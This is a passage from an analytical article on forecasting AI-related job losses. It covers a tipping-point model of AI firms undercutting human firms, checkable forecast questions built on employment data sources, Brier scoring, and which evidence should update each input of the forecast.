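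In the other version, people and AI work in separate, competing firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point all-AI firms can produce more cheaply than all-human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs.

A firm that uses both people and AI can replace one person at a time, but when human firms and AI firms sell the same product, customers buy the cheaper one. If a human firm's cost is $100 per unit and an AI firm's cost falls from $101 to $99, that 2% improvement moves the whole market to the AI firm. Imas and colleagues conclude that a gain too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise an economy near such a tipping point, while large gains could change little in an economy far from it.

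Their result comes from a model and doesn't predict a date. The 0.85 depends on invented numbers, and today's teams of AI agents scored 0.48 to 0.68 on the same scale in experiments that Imas and colleagues cite. Real firms' costs also vary. If human firms' costs were spread evenly between $90 and $110, the same fall from $101 to $99 would undercut 10% of them instead of all. Even work that a new technology has made obsolete can take years to disappear. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus points out that employment in photographic processing took from 2010 to 2015 to halve.

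A forecaster should still ask, for each occupation, whether AI is entering existing teams or competing with them from outside. The formula suits the first situation. In the second, the call centre could lose all 100 posts because its clients moved to an AI-only rival, even though its own system resolved 40% of calls. For such occupations, it is better to compare the prices of the human and AI services and to give some probability to a loss several times larger than the formula produces.

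### Questions that can be checked

Total employment is a poor test of an AI forecast. A lasting loss of 132,000 jobs is 0.08% of US employment, while the middle half of Metaculus's forecast for 2027 is more than four percentage points wide. Narrower questions work better if there are separate ones for announcements, payroll effects and lasting losses.

| Subject | Question | Source and date | Where things stand |
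|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | Will US employers announce more than 150,000 cuts under Challenger's "Artificial Intelligence" heading in 2027? | Challenger's year-end report, January 2028 | 142,393 from January to November 2026 |
| Employers' own reports | Will at least 17% of McKinsey's respondents report that AI reduced headcount over the past year? | McKinsey's 2027 survey, probably August 2027 | 14% in 2026; 39% expect a reduction |
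| Payroll effects | Will the shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations be above 23% in June 2027? | Stanford's dashboard of ADP payroll data, September 2027 | 19% in June 2026 |
| Payroll effects | Will the US have at least 5% fewer customer service representatives in May 2027 than in May 2025? | Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual occupational survey, 2028 | The May 2025 estimate is the baseline |
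| Lasting losses | Will at least 85% of the posts in a fixed sample of 2026 AI-attributed layoffs still be gone on December 31, 2028? | Layoff notices, job adverts and company reports, early 2029 | The forecaster draws the sample now |

The 17% threshold is the value *r* predicts from the 39%. The 23% threshold is roughly what the young workers' shortfall would reach at last year's pace, and the 85% threshold matches a reversal rate of 15%. A result on either side of these thresholds is therefore informative.

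The forecaster should write the rules for each question before the answer is known. For announcements, the rules should use the total Challenger first publishes and exclude the heading "Technological Update (possibly AI)". For the occupational survey, Metaculus's rules are a good model because they hold the 2025 job classifications fixed and convert later data back to them. The Bureau advises caution in using the survey to follow trends. Each year's estimate draws on several rounds of data, so a sudden fall in employment would show up late.

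Payroll questions measure changes in employment but don't identify the cause. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that interest-rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries through mid-2025. If it also explained a quarter of Stanford's 19%, about 14 points would remain. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found the hiring slowdown began after the Federal Reserve started raising rates but before ChatGPT came out. A shortfall above 23% would therefore support a forecast of falling employment in exposed occupations more strongly than a claim that AI caused the fall.

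Lasting losses are the hardest to measure, because no official series tracks individual jobs. A forecaster could list 50 employers that named AI as a reason for cutting at least 100 US jobs in 2026, and take the number, place and date of each cut from layoff notices. Two years later, the forecaster would count the jobs that had come back, including those under a new title, and record separately those that had come back abroad. The forecaster should also note when each employer's AI system began doing the work, if it ever did. Otherwise, jobs that stayed unfilled because sales fell would be counted as jobs that AI replaced. The sample will miss hires that firms never made, so the payroll questions have to cover those.

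The performance track also needs a question about use. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a prediction-market page, quotes a 2025 expert panel's forecast that generative AI would assist 8% of American work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the survey data that would settle the question, and the top of Meng and Chen's range, 6.3%, is already most of the way to 8%. This series measures hours in which AI helps, not work that AI does to standard, so it should limit the estimate of AI use rather than replace it.

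### Scoring

The Brier score is a simple rule for scoring forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25.

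For a number, the forecaster can state the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds and average the scores. Suppose the forecast for Challenger's 2027 AI total is:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it | Outcome if the total is 120,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 100,000 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 150,000 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 200,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
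| 300,000 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average score is 0.083, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. The forecaster should therefore score a simple baseline on the same thresholds, such as a forecast that next year's total will be within a third of this year's.

Scores for announcements, payroll effects and lasting losses should stay separate. Someone who treats announcements as displacement might give a 90% chance both to more than 150,000 announced cuts and to a shortfall above 23%. If the first happens and the second does not, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81. The average of 0.41 would hide that this person understands employers' plans but misjudges their effect on employment.

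A few questions cannot show who forecasts well. Asking about twenty occupations instead of one helps, but less than it seems to, because one recession could push all twenty in the same direction. Forecasters should also keep dated copies of their old forecasts and score those made a year ahead separately from those made a month ahead.

### What should change each input

| Input | Evidence that should change it | Evidence that should not |
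|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts (*P*) | New surveys asking employers for the size of the change they expect | One company's announcement |
| Realisation ratio (*r*) | Reported cuts divided by earlier expected cuts, in jobs if possible | A fall in total payrolls |
| Share resting on measured performance (*s*) | Dated tests that firms ran before cutting | Employers' statements that AI did the work |
| Chance of reversal (*q*) | Counts of refilled posts | Surveys of regret, or analysts' predictions |
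| Share of hours done to standard | Tests by employers on the same kind of work | Exam scores, or a benchmark of different work |
| Share of employers using AI so | Records of AI handling live work without people redoing it | Licences bought |
| Pass-through | Headcount in teams with AI compared with similar teams still waiting for it | Time savings that workers report |

If 25% of McKinsey's respondents report AI-related reductions in 2027, the ratio for that year is 25/39, or 0.64. That result should be pooled with the earlier one rather than replacing it. The pooled ratio is (14 + 25)/(32 + 39) = 0.55, which would raise the belief track from 132,000 to about 165,000 with the other inputs unchanged. If the CFO Survey asks its executives what AI did to employment in 2026, their answers would give a ratio measured in jobs, which should count for more than either McKinsey figure.

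Pass-through will probably take the longest of the inputs to estimate precisely from national data. One of Meng and Chen's comparisons covers 686 occupations. If its estimate stayed the same, the margin of error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% before the data could rule out a pass-through of 100%. Until then, a forecaster should change this input mainly on evidence from individual firms.

The inputs also tend to move together. If AI improves faster than expected, more planned cuts go ahead, more of them rest on working systems, and fewer firms rehire. In that case, with *r* at 0.6, *s* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, the belief track gives 271,000 lasting cuts. If AI improves more slowly than expected and the values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, it gives 69,000. This range is more than twice as wide as the range from changing *q* alone.
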